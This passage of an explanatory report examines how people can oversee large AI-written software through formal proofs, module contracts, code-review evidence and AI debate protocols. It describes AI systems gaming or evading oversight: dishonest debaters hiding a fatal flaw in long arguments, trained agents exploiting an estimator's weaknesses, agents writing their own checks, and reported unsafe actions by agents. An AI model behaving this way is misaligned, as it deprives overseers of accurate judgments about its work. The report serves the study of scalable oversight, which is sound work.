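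The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. (*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the company's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million.) The proofs rest on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a formal description of how AArch64 processors, the kind in most phones, carry out instructions. People therefore had to judge 0.4% as many lines as the agents wrote. But 26,000 lines is three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the result. The processor description should be reusable for other AArch64 programs.

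The main guarantees concern a whole conversation between two phones:

- **Handshake secrecy:** nobody else learns the secret that the phones agree on at the start.
- **Authentication:** Alice's phone accepts a message as Bob's only if it came from Bob.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the conversation can become private again once the phones have exchanged new keys.

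No single function in the library can provide any of these properties. Separately checked modules can lose such properties when connected, so it matters that the agents proved them for the whole program. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol implementation.

The strength of the guarantees varies. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key. A computational proof models attacks more realistically, by treating the attacker as a program with limited time and bounding its chance of success. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography. The only proof that covers an attacker with a future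 quantum computer is a symbolic proof of handshake secrecy.

The agents worked on a small command-line program linked with `libsignal`, which sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. They did not verify key generation or the rest of the library. Assuming that keys are generated securely is a serious assumption, because if a phone chose its keys predictably, an attacker could guess them and read everything even though every theorem held. Ganglani adds that the proofs don't cover crashes, memory leaks or the Signal app itself.

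The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities, according to a WIRED report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). That is unsurprising for code that cryptographers have studied for years, but it leaves open whether the specifications were strict enough to catch anything. To test this, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than failing to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents had given up, but it covers only two bugs that the researchers already knew about.

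EconoTimes also reports that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. That could still be a lot of code to review. If the codebase includes the proofs, 1% is about 65,000 lines, more than the whole trusted base.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

Signal's protocol has an unusually well-studied definition of security. Most libraries have no formal specification at all, so Anthropic and Theorem started from something many of them do have, which is fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The same function can serve as the subject of a theorem:

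```
fuzz test:  for each generated string of bytes,
            run Entry(bytes) and report any crash

theorem:    for every string of bytes shorter than 64 MB,
            Entry(bytes) exits normally
```

The theorem covers far more inputs than the test. There are about 10²⁴ strings of ten bytes alone, and a machine that tried a billion of them per second would need 38 million years to finish.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems about the compiled code of 123 libraries. The theorems cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program "exits normally" if it finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Assertions are checks that programmers write into the code, so they can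 make a no-crash theorem stronger. For example, if an entry point compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input, the theorem implies that compression never loses data.

If a program crashes on some input, the theorem is false and cannot be proved until someone fixes the program. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One allowed certain inputs to overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. These libraries had already undergone the kind of testing that the tested-interfaces version of the proposal relies on, so the bugs are good evidence that proof can find errors such testing misses.

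The guarantees are narrow, however. The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design used in few phones or personal computers, and they assume that Linux behaves as the researchers modeled it. The programs run a single thread, so the proofs don't address races between threads. The same library compiled for a laptop contains different machine instructions, and a compiler bug could make it crash even though the RISC-V version can't. The bug fixes are in the source code, so they can also be used on other processors.

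Most of these theorems also don't require the library to do its job. An XML reader that returned without reading anything would never crash, so a theorem that the reader never crashes would, alone, be a poor constraint on an AI system that rewrote the library.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This proof is closer to full correctness than the theorem about the Lean version because it rules out a compressor that does nothing.

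### Long proofs and large programs

According to OpenNET, Anthropic's proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of seL4's proof. Proof length also depends on the language of the code, the strength of the theorem and the habits of whoever writes the proof, so Claude didn't necessarily verify 900 times as much software.

Two other projects from the same autumn show how much it varies. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) had agents write proofs about cryptographic code in SymCrypt, a Microsoft library. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified just-in-time engine, which translates programs into machine code while they run.

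| Project | Code | Proof, in lines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 | 14 |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 |
| Anthropic, typical program | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 | 33 |
| Theorem Labs | 6,000 lines of Rocq | 215,000 | 36 |
| *SafeJIT* | 6,500 lines of C | 485,000 | 75 |

Ho and colleagues needed the least proof per line of code, even though they proved both that the code never crashes and that it computes the right results. Rust accounts for much of the difference. Its rules restrict when two names can refer to the same memory, and separation logic exists to reason about that kind of sharing. A tool called Aeneas relies on those rules to turn Rust code into simple mathematical functions in Lean, so the proofs don't have to deal with memory. This approach requires trusting Aeneas and the compiler. Proofs about machine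 code avoid trusting the compiler, but they have to account for every instruction.

The *SafeJIT* proof is long partly because it covers machine code for two kinds of processor. An earlier version of the engine had a ratio of 45, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added optimisations. Faster code tends to be more complicated, and the proof has to show that the added complexity does no harm.

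The verified programs are small in every project that reports its code size. Das and colleagues describe a version of Windows with more than 40 million lines, over 2,000 times as many as Ho and colleagues verified. AI systems have so far made proof practical for many important small programs, but not for a very large one.

*SafeJIT* also provides some evidence about how much proof must be rechecked when code changes. Its developers compile each code generator as a separate function, and Lean reuses proofs that a change doesn't affect, so changing one function mostly requires rechecking only that function's proof. Module boundaries should give the same advantage under the proposal, which partly answers Lamport's complaint that splitting proofs along such boundaries adds work without any benefit.

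### Proofs that skip the interfaces

The Signal and Anthropic proofs differ from the proposal as its supporters usually describe it. People approved the properties of a complete compiled program, and the proof had to cover everything inside it. Nobody reviewed a contract for each function in `libsignal` and then trusted the functions to fit together. A proof of that length almost certainly contains many statements about individual functions as internal steps, but an overseer doesn't have to read them, because the proof fails if one of them is false or too weak.

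The advantage applies only within the verified program. The Signal theorem describes a small test program that calls `libsignal`. The Signal app might call the library's functions in another order, ignore an error or store a key insecurely. Similarly, an Anthropic proof covers a library only as its entry point uses it. If an entry point for an XML reader always creates the reader, gives it a complete file and then deletes the reader, the theorem doesn't cover an application that deletes the reader halfway through a file. A contract would have to specify whether that is allowed, and a proof that the library meets the contract would cover every application that obeyed it.

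Once a program becomes part of a larger system, a proof of the whole program covers only one module of that system. The online shop's services, for example, run as separate programs on separate machines. Even if each had a proof as thorough as Signal's, the shop could still charge Alice twice.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a practical way to check the boundary between programs by running the AI-written software against independent programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH. Of the project's four automatic checks, only this one tested how the software communicates with programs other people had written. The researchers had to build another of the checks themselves, to look for running times that depend on secrets, because the prover has no such check.

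### Can AI systems write the contracts?

If people no longer read the internal contracts, machines have to write them. This is harder than it sounds, because a contract can be true and still be useless to the module that depends on it. Suppose the shop gives a 10% discount before charging the customer:

```
method Discount(price: int) returns (p: int)
  requires 0 < price
  ensures  p <= price
{
  p := price - price / 10;
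}

method Checkout(balance: int, price: int)
  returns (ok: bool, left: int)
  requires 0 < price && 0 <= balance
{
  var p := Discount(price);
  ok, left := Charge(balance, p);
}
```

Dafny accepts `Discount`, whose contract correctly states that the discounted price is no higher than the original. It rejects `Checkout` because `Charge` requires a positive amount and `Discount`'s contract allows a result of zero or less. The code is fine, since a positive price always stays positive after the discount. The contract needs another line, `ensures 0 < p`, but nothing in `Discount` shows that a caller will need it, so whoever writes the contract has to look at the calling code too.

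DafnyCOMP, a benchmark from 2025, joined between two and five functions into small programs and required AI models to write contracts with which Dafny could verify the whole program. The best model succeeded on 7% of the programs. Current models would probably do better, because the result is older than every AI-written proof described above, and agents that can prove properties of `libsignal` have to find intermediate statements that fit together. People have cited the result as a sign that AI systems can't reason across module boundaries, which was a fair reading at the time.

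On VeruSAGE-Bench, by contrast, AI agents have completed 94% of 849 proof tasks, taken from Rust systems that human experts had already verified with a tool called Verus. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so the difference in scores doesn't show progress on one problem. In DafnyCOMP the model had to choose the contracts. In VeruSAGE-Bench the agent receives the code and its specification and has to write the proof, after experts have divided the system into parts and chosen contracts for which a proof exists. The 94% therefore supports the overseer's second condition, that each module meets its contract, much more than the first, that the contracts together imply what the overseer wants.

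The remaining 6%, about 51 tasks, is also less alarming than a 6% error rate would be for a human reviewer, who doesn't know when they have missed a bug. When an agent fails to find a proof, the checker reports the failure, so the overseer can hold back that module or ask for another attempt.

Theorem Labs' translation project shows how much good interfaces help AI systems. The project's source textbook, *Logical Foundations*, contains 1,276 statements written in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. Over 90% of them depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. When a model had to translate a statement along with everything it depended on, each further dependency cut the number of successes to about a third. No attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem Labs estimates that this approach would have completed fewer than 20% of the statements.

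The company then gave the models the verified translations of earlier statements and asked only for the next one. The agents completed 97% of the statements without human help. Working module by module helped much more here than Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke found it did with model checkers in 2008, and probably for a different reason. A model checker runs out of memory for states, whereas a language model loses track of a long problem. But the interfaces here were ideal, because every verified translation matched its original exactly. An ordinary contract like the one for `Discount` may leave out something the next module needs.

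### Contracts in ordinary language

Most software has no formal contracts, so some AI reviewers keep the division into modules but describe each function in ordinary language. The reviewer of `Checkout` might read "Discount takes 10% off the price" instead of the code. Like any reader of that description, it would correctly assume that the discounted price is still positive, which the formal contract did not guarantee.

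The same habit makes the method unreliable. If the summary of `Charge` is "takes the amount from the customer's balance", a reviewer may assume that a failed charge leaves the balance unchanged, even if the code changes it. When one model writes a mistaken summary, the next model relies on it, and no proof checker checks the summary first.

The test results are mixed. In the nearest comparison, Anthropic's experiment with old logic bugs, informal proofs (careful step-by-step arguments in ordinary language) did about as well as plain reading when the model knew which rule was broken and slightly worse when it didn't. The researchers concluded that the simplest methods worked best, so informal proofs seem to add little to reading the code. OpenAI's review model did better when it had access to the whole repository, so a summary may also leave out what a reviewer needs.

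These methods can still be worth using to find bugs, because a developer can confirm a suspected bug with a test. They provide much weaker grounds for approving software. When an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong in any function, an overseer learns little about how the functions work together.

### Oversight that doesn't grow with the code

Even if machines write every proof, people have to approve specifications, and more software normally means more specifications. Theorem Labs argues that for some kinds of work this needn't be so. Many changes to software are supposed to leave its behaviour alone. Programmers translate it into another language, make it faster, spread the work over several processors or reorganise the code. All these tasks can share one specification:

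```
for every input:  new(input) = old(input)
```

People review the rule once, and a program applies it to each new case, so defining correctness takes the same human effort for ten programs as for ten thousand. Theorem Labs describes this effort as O(1), in contrast to O(n), which grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

The company's translation of *Logical Foundations* tested the idea. For each of the 1,276 statements, a program called rocq-dove read the original and produced a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. An agent wrote the Lean version, another tool converted it back into Rocq, and the agent had to prove that the result was equivalent to the original. Nobody wrote a separate definition of correctness for any statement.

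Rocq and Lean have separate types for the same things, such as whole numbers, so a translation can't be equal to its source. The usual substitute is isomorphism, which requires a way to convert each item into its counterpart and back without loss. That works for numbers but is too weak for theorems. In Lean, any two true statements are isomorphic, because a proof of either can be converted into a proof of the other. "1 = 1" would therefore be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct. To prevent this, Theorem Labs's shared rule required the parts of each statement to correspond as well as the whole.

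This was a vacuous specification, and it would have affected all 1,276 translations at once. Constant oversight concentrates the risk in a single rule. That is a reasonable tradeoff because experts can spend weeks on one rule but not on every contract. Still, the overseer should expect that rule to receive far more scrutiny than an ordinary contract.

An equivalence rule also protects callers that rely on behaviour no contract promises, such as the order in which the shop's payment service lists past charges. A new version proved equivalent to the old one returns them in the same order. The rule protects only what it compares, so if it compares only outputs, the new version may still be slower.

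A perfect translation also preserves the old program's mistakes. If the original `PlaceOrder` takes payment for the goods and then fails to charge for delivery, the translation does the same. Theorem Labs' method shows that a change has made nothing worse, which is useful only if somebody had good reason to trust the original program.

Human labour didn't quite stay constant in the project either. Six very difficult statements held up 33 others, and people spent about 15 hours solving the six by hand. That is far less than the 2.75 person-years the company estimates for doing everything manually, and better models may make this work unnecessary. The examples also came from a textbook. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a larger task of the same kind, in which parallel coding agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks.

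The no-crash theorems from fuzz tests similarly use one definition for all 239 entry points, because "the program exits normally" means the same thing for an XML reader as for an image library. The rule that a new version does what the old one did and the rule that no version crashes together cover a good deal of routine work.

Neither rule helps with new behaviour. When the shop introduces store credit, no older program shows whether credit expires, whether customers can give it away, or what happens to it after a refund. Theorem Labs expects much of the work in a growing codebase to be transforming existing features, so that a new feature's specification follows easily from the old ones. That may be true of adding a second currency to `Charge`, but it seems unlikely to be true of store credit, because the rules for credit depend on what the shop's owners want.

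How much oversight the method saves therefore depends on what share of changes add new behaviour. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 changes to the shop, of which 800 only translate, speed up or reorganise existing code. One rule covers those 800, so people have to review specifications only for the other 200, a fivefold saving. But if the systems make 10,000 changes in the same proportions, people have to review 2,000 specifications, so their work still grows as fast as the code does. The amount of oversight would stay constant only if the codebase stopped acquiring new behaviour.

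## How well do people judge software one piece at a time?

People find a larger share of the defects in a small piece of code than in a large one, which is a good reason to ask an overseer to read one contract at a time. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli planted extra defects in code changes to an open-source program. They then had 50 software developers, 46 of them professionals, each review one small change and two larger ones. The developers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change.

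Reviewers also give each file less attention when a change includes many files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before adding them to a program. With each extra file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files lower the odds by about 60%.

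But files were least likely to need a later bug fix when they came from pull requests of around ten files, and more likely when the pull request was very small or very large. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context. Programmers may also make many tiny changes to files that already cause trouble, and this kind of data can't separate the two explanations. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, so a large number of comments is weak evidence that a file is sound.

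The order of the files matters too. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. Some participants saw those two files in the opposite order. One bug was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the other bug, a missing `break` statement that led to a wrong shipping cost, the difference was small enough to be chance. Most participants thought the position of the bugs had made no difference to them.

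The five files totaled only about 250 lines, and 30 of the 106 developers found neither bug. An overseer who has to approve 200 contracts in alphabetical order will probably read `Charge` more carefully than `Refund`. But the discount bug broke a documented rule. If someone had written that rule as a contract, a prover would have found the bug wherever the file appeared in the order.

Reviewers also mostly find defects of a different kind from these bugs. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 75% of the defects reviewers found made the code harder to maintain but did not make it do the wrong thing. An overseer who stops reading code may therefore lose less protection against bugs than people expect. The overseer mainly loses a check on maintainability, which contracts don't cover. That matters less if AI systems do all the maintenance, but engineers sometimes have to repair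 a system by hand, as they did during Amazon's DynamoDB outage.

### Defects that need knowledge of two places

Some defects, which researchers call delocalised, are easy to find only if a reader combines knowledge of several parts of the code. The free-delivery fault in `PlaceOrder` is an example, because the call `Charge(left, delivery)` looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that `Charge` rejects an amount of zero.

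The most useful experiment for an overseer would compare the interface faults missed by reviewers who saw a single module with those missed by reviewers who saw the whole program. Few experiments come close. The nearest evidence is from ordinary reviews in which some defects happened to be delocalised, meaning that the information needed to spot them was spread across the code.

In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood concluded that many of the defects that reviewers had found hardest to spot were delocalised, meaning that finding them required knowledge from outside the class under review (a class is a kind of module). The reviewers were 47 computer science students, and the code contained 20 defects. On average, about half of the students found each of the nine defects that required such knowledge, compared with about three-quarters for each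 of the other 11. Two of the nine were missed by every student.

Baum and colleagues also measured participants' working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind while using them. Developers with more working memory were moderately better at finding delocalised defects, but hardly better at finding other kinds. This fits the idea that delocalised defects are hard to find because developers must keep several pieces of code in mind at once.

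Contracts ought to help with that, because they give a reader less to keep in mind. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood tried something similar in a later experiment with 64 students. One group wrote a short specification of each method as they read it, to consult when another method called it. They did not find significantly more defects than the students who read the code in their own way. However, the students who wrote specifications collectively found every defect, while the other group missed some.

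That result is discouraging for the proposal, but the students in the experiment derived their specifications from the code they were checking, so a student who misread a method could repeat the mistake in its specification. Under the proposal, a machine instead checks that the code satisfies the contract.

Reading everything first may itself help reviewers. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking experiments on code review. Participants who spent longer reading through all the code before examining particular lines found the defect sooner. An overseer could likewise read a full set of contracts before examining any one closely, if there are few enough to read in one sitting.

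### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change is unlikely to work. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) points out that AI systems remove this safeguard. When an AI-written change has passed its automated tests, nothing forces the reviewer to find out whether they understand it.

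Spinellis expects reviewers to overestimate their understanding, for reasons that psychologists have studied in other settings. People think they can explain how a sewing machine or a photocopier works until someone asks them to. They also tend to show automation bias, which means they check less carefully when an automatic system has made a recommendation, so they accept wrong suggestions and miss problems that the system overlooked. Spinellis adds that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. The argument is reasonable, but it applies findings about other tasks to code review, and Spinellis does not measure how many more bugs reviewers miss in AI-written code.

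The volume of code is a simpler problem. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines because nobody had time to review it, though the code wasn't necessarily bad. Traditional formal inspections covered about 100 lines an hour, so one person would have needed 130 hours at that rate. Few teams can spend that long on one change, especially if heavy use of AI also doubles the number of changes, as in the data Jain cites.

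Contracts reduce how much people have to read. But if an AI system also drafts the contracts, they will look plausible too, and automation bias makes people overlook omissions such as a missing clause.

### Ten minutes each

Module-by-module checking is one case of factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a large intellectual problem by dividing it into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing about the rest. Researchers became interested in it as a way to build and supervise AI systems whose work is too large for one person to follow.

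In autumn 2018, the research organisation Ought tested an extreme version of piecemeal work in which programmers worked in relay. Each programmer had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and code to another who had not seen the earlier work. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem. The 103 programmers who took part started 40 problems and solved four.

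Several limitations weaken this negative result. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems probably received too little time for anyone to solve them. The organisers also did not rigorously compare the players with people working alone, and the players had little practice at dividing problems.

The way the relays failed is more informative than the number that failed. The longest chain had 41 players, and a bug in a single line survived to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which is the kind of task a good contract defines. Finding a bug was harder to separate from the rest because it often required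 understanding both the problem and the code.

### Judging one step of an argument

A later experiment is closer to an overseer's job, which is to judge work rather than produce it. Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert who had read it made a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported it with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim passed only if every step passed, much as an overseer would approve a system only if every module passed.

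The researchers tested 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 true claims and one false one. With another plausible setting, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judging the steps separately gave some information, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates.

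In eight of the nine arguments that wrongly passed, judges did not notice that important evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Nothing showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

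The judges' mistake resembles approving the contract for `Sort` that required the prices to be in order but not to be the right prices. In both cases, each statement is acceptable by itself, and the problem is an omission. The judges were evaluating ordinary language, though. A prover would have exposed the gap by failing to derive the conclusion from the supporting claims.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

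AI debate is meant to help a human judge find the weak step in an argument. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to one small claim, and the judge decides only that claim. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often give a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being faulty. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

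For example, suppose someone claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59, and none from 60 to 89. (If it weren't prime, it would have a factor in one of these ranges.) The first two statements are true and the third is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can find this mistake. But for a number with hundreds of digits, a fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. If someone makes the same kind of argument about such a number, both debaters can know that one of the statements is false, but neither can work out which.

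A chain of contracts can have the same problem. Suppose the shop's contracts are in ordinary language:

```
client:    sends each order once
order:     requests one charge for each order it receives
payment:   makes each requested charge once
database:  keeps every charge it has confirmed
--------------------------------------------------------
therefore: a customer pays once for each order
```

Each line looks reasonable, but some customers pay twice. When the client loses its connection, it retries with a new order number. This satisfies its contract, which requires it to send each numbered order once, but the customer wanted only one order. The word "order" means an order number in the contracts and a decision to buy in the conclusion.

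A careful reader may notice this in five lines. In a system with 1,000 contracts, the shop's owner may know from complaints that something is wrong while neither the owner nor the AI system that wrote the software can find the cause. If one contract is at fault, a reviewer who reads ten at random has a 1% chance of seeing it.

A proof checker examines every step it is given, so one bad step can't be hidden among a million good ones. In the shop, a formal proof would need to rely on the statement that each decision to buy has only one order number. That statement is false, so the proof would fail.

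The checker can't detect a wrong specification. If an AI system writes the conclusion as "the shop charges at most once for each order number", the proof succeeds even though customers still pay twice. Someone has to notice that the conclusion is about the wrong thing. In a large project, that can again mean looking for one mistake among thousands of reasonable lines, such as the trusted lines behind Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal.

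### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a reply to the obfuscated arguments problem. They change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim, such as that a program is correct, and divides it into a few smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
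3. The prover picks one of these probabilities, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim further.
4. This continues until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. The prover gains points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points when it is wrong.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still give the whole claim almost no chance. If the prover bets that a part's chance is above 90%, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so an obfuscated argument no longer gives the prover an advantage.

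Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own on average against any dishonest prover, using only moderately more computation than the prover does. For an honest prover to succeed, two further assumptions are necessary. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the whole:

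```
if each part is wrong with probability at most ε,
the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε
```

ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) analyzes it under the name fractional block sensitivity. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies wouldn't change the conclusion that most studies support it. That claim has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

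Software built from contracts is much less stable, because every contract has to hold. If ten contracts each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time. So ρ is 10, and it rises with each added contract. The debate can divide the contracts in stages, but then the fragility multiplies from stage to stage. With 1,024 contracts and ten rounds of halving, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/2,048 of a point. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that to distinguish an honest prover from a dishonest one. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the software even if it is correct.

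Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer's AI system could make its case more stable by supplying many tests, so that the case doesn't depend on any single one. This works only if the tests are fairly independent. A thousand tests based on the same description of the shop can all make the same mistake, such as treating a repeated order as a new one.

The theorem also assumes that the judge decides the last small claim correctly. Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence even when they had only one step to consider. Someone deciding whether a single contract says what the shop's owners want could make the same mistake, and the wrong side would then win the debate.

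The main theorem was wrong in an early version of the paper because of how it defined stability, which a July 2026 revision corrects. The corrected theorem still describes only what happens when both sides play well, and training may not produce such players. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI agents to play prover-estimator games and found that they learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information.

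## Does evidence from human-written software carry over to AI-written software?

The studies of interface faults and hidden dependencies describe programs that teams of people wrote. Lutz traced the interface faults in two spacecraft mainly to insufficient communication between teams. When a single AI agent (a language model that edits and runs code by itself) writes both sides of an interface, no second team is involved. But large projects use many agents at once, and miscommunication occurs between them too. The older findings about what causes interface faults therefore carry over better than the percentages do. Nobody seems to have counted what share of the bugs in AI-written software lies between modules, so there is no figure to compare with the 39% and the 68%.

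### Large programs written by agents

The most detailed accounts of such programs come from companies that sell coding agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that the company's agent, Codex, wrote from scratch in five months, initially using GPT-5. The product grew to about a million lines. The engineers, three at first and later seven, wrote none of the code. They set priorities and acceptance criteria and could review changes, but other agents did nearly all the reviewing.

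The team gave the code a rigid structure instead of reading it. The code for each business area has the same layers, from data types to user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Automatic checks reject any change that breaks this rule. Lopopolo says that teams usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it from the start.

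Such checks probably miss the same things as a matrix of function calls, and could easily overlook a hidden dependency like the one the shop's accounting tool had. Codex also wrote the checks, so an overseer who relies on them should at least confirm that they reject a change that breaks the rules.

The structure alone didn't keep the code tidy. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop" until they gave that job to background agents. One rule they added blocks code that guesses the shape of incoming data, since such guesses lead directly to interface faults. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over years.

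Anthropic's experiment provides more evidence about what happens when parts of a program interact. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks in early 2026 writing a 100,000-line compiler. The agents chose their own tasks, while Carlini worked mostly on the tests. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, but towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke existing ones.

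The kernel caused a different problem, because every agent ran into the same bug and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled. Agents could now work on different files, but some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked separately. A thousand files form 499,500 pairs, so Carlini needed a search method to find the pairs that failed. He also needed GCC, and most new software has no such reference program.

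According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, later reviewed this code and was generally impressed.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had agents write a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Hundreds of them worked on the same copy of the code with few conflicts. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin calls the work "almost entirely runnable" but says the company expected imperfections and didn't intend the browser for outside use.

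By late 2026, agents were also building commercial products this way. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang on ChatGPT's advertising product, which Codex built with no human-written code. The team relied on several layers of tests and reviewed changes in batches. Yang described failures including "slop" and unsafe actions by agents.

Basecamp, a project-management service, offers the clearest example of piecemeal approval failing. In an August 2026 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for DHH*), Basecamp's technology chief, David Heinemeier Hansson, recalls letting designers add features with AI agents around February. Each change seemed defensible, but together they "destroyed the architecture", and programmers had to repair it by hand. Hansson says things are quite different now. On a later project, a version of the Linux operating system,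 he checked the overall shape of all the new code but read individual lines only where they were critical.

These accounts show that agents can produce large working programs. They are much weaker evidence about faults, because none of them includes a fault count and the companies chose which projects to write about.

### Agents on two sides of an interface

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how agents' work fits together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the library, and the two could send each other messages. The researchers then merged the two versions and ran the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of 2025, succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features.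 In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30% with four.

Messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly improve success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. The small number of conflicts in Cursor's browser is therefore less reassuring, since two changes can merge cleanly and still be incompatible.

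The researchers also looked for the causes of 50 failures. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Unlike Lutz's spacecraft teams, which often lacked information, these agents had it and didn't use it. A check that rejects incompatible code would help more with this problem than better documentation would.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. They used two kinds of task:

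- **Complementary tasks** need a shared interface. For example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes a caller that expects a dictionary.
- **Contradictory tasks** require incompatible changes to the same code, although a joint solution exists. For example, two new options compete for the same position in a command, and the solution is to give each its own.

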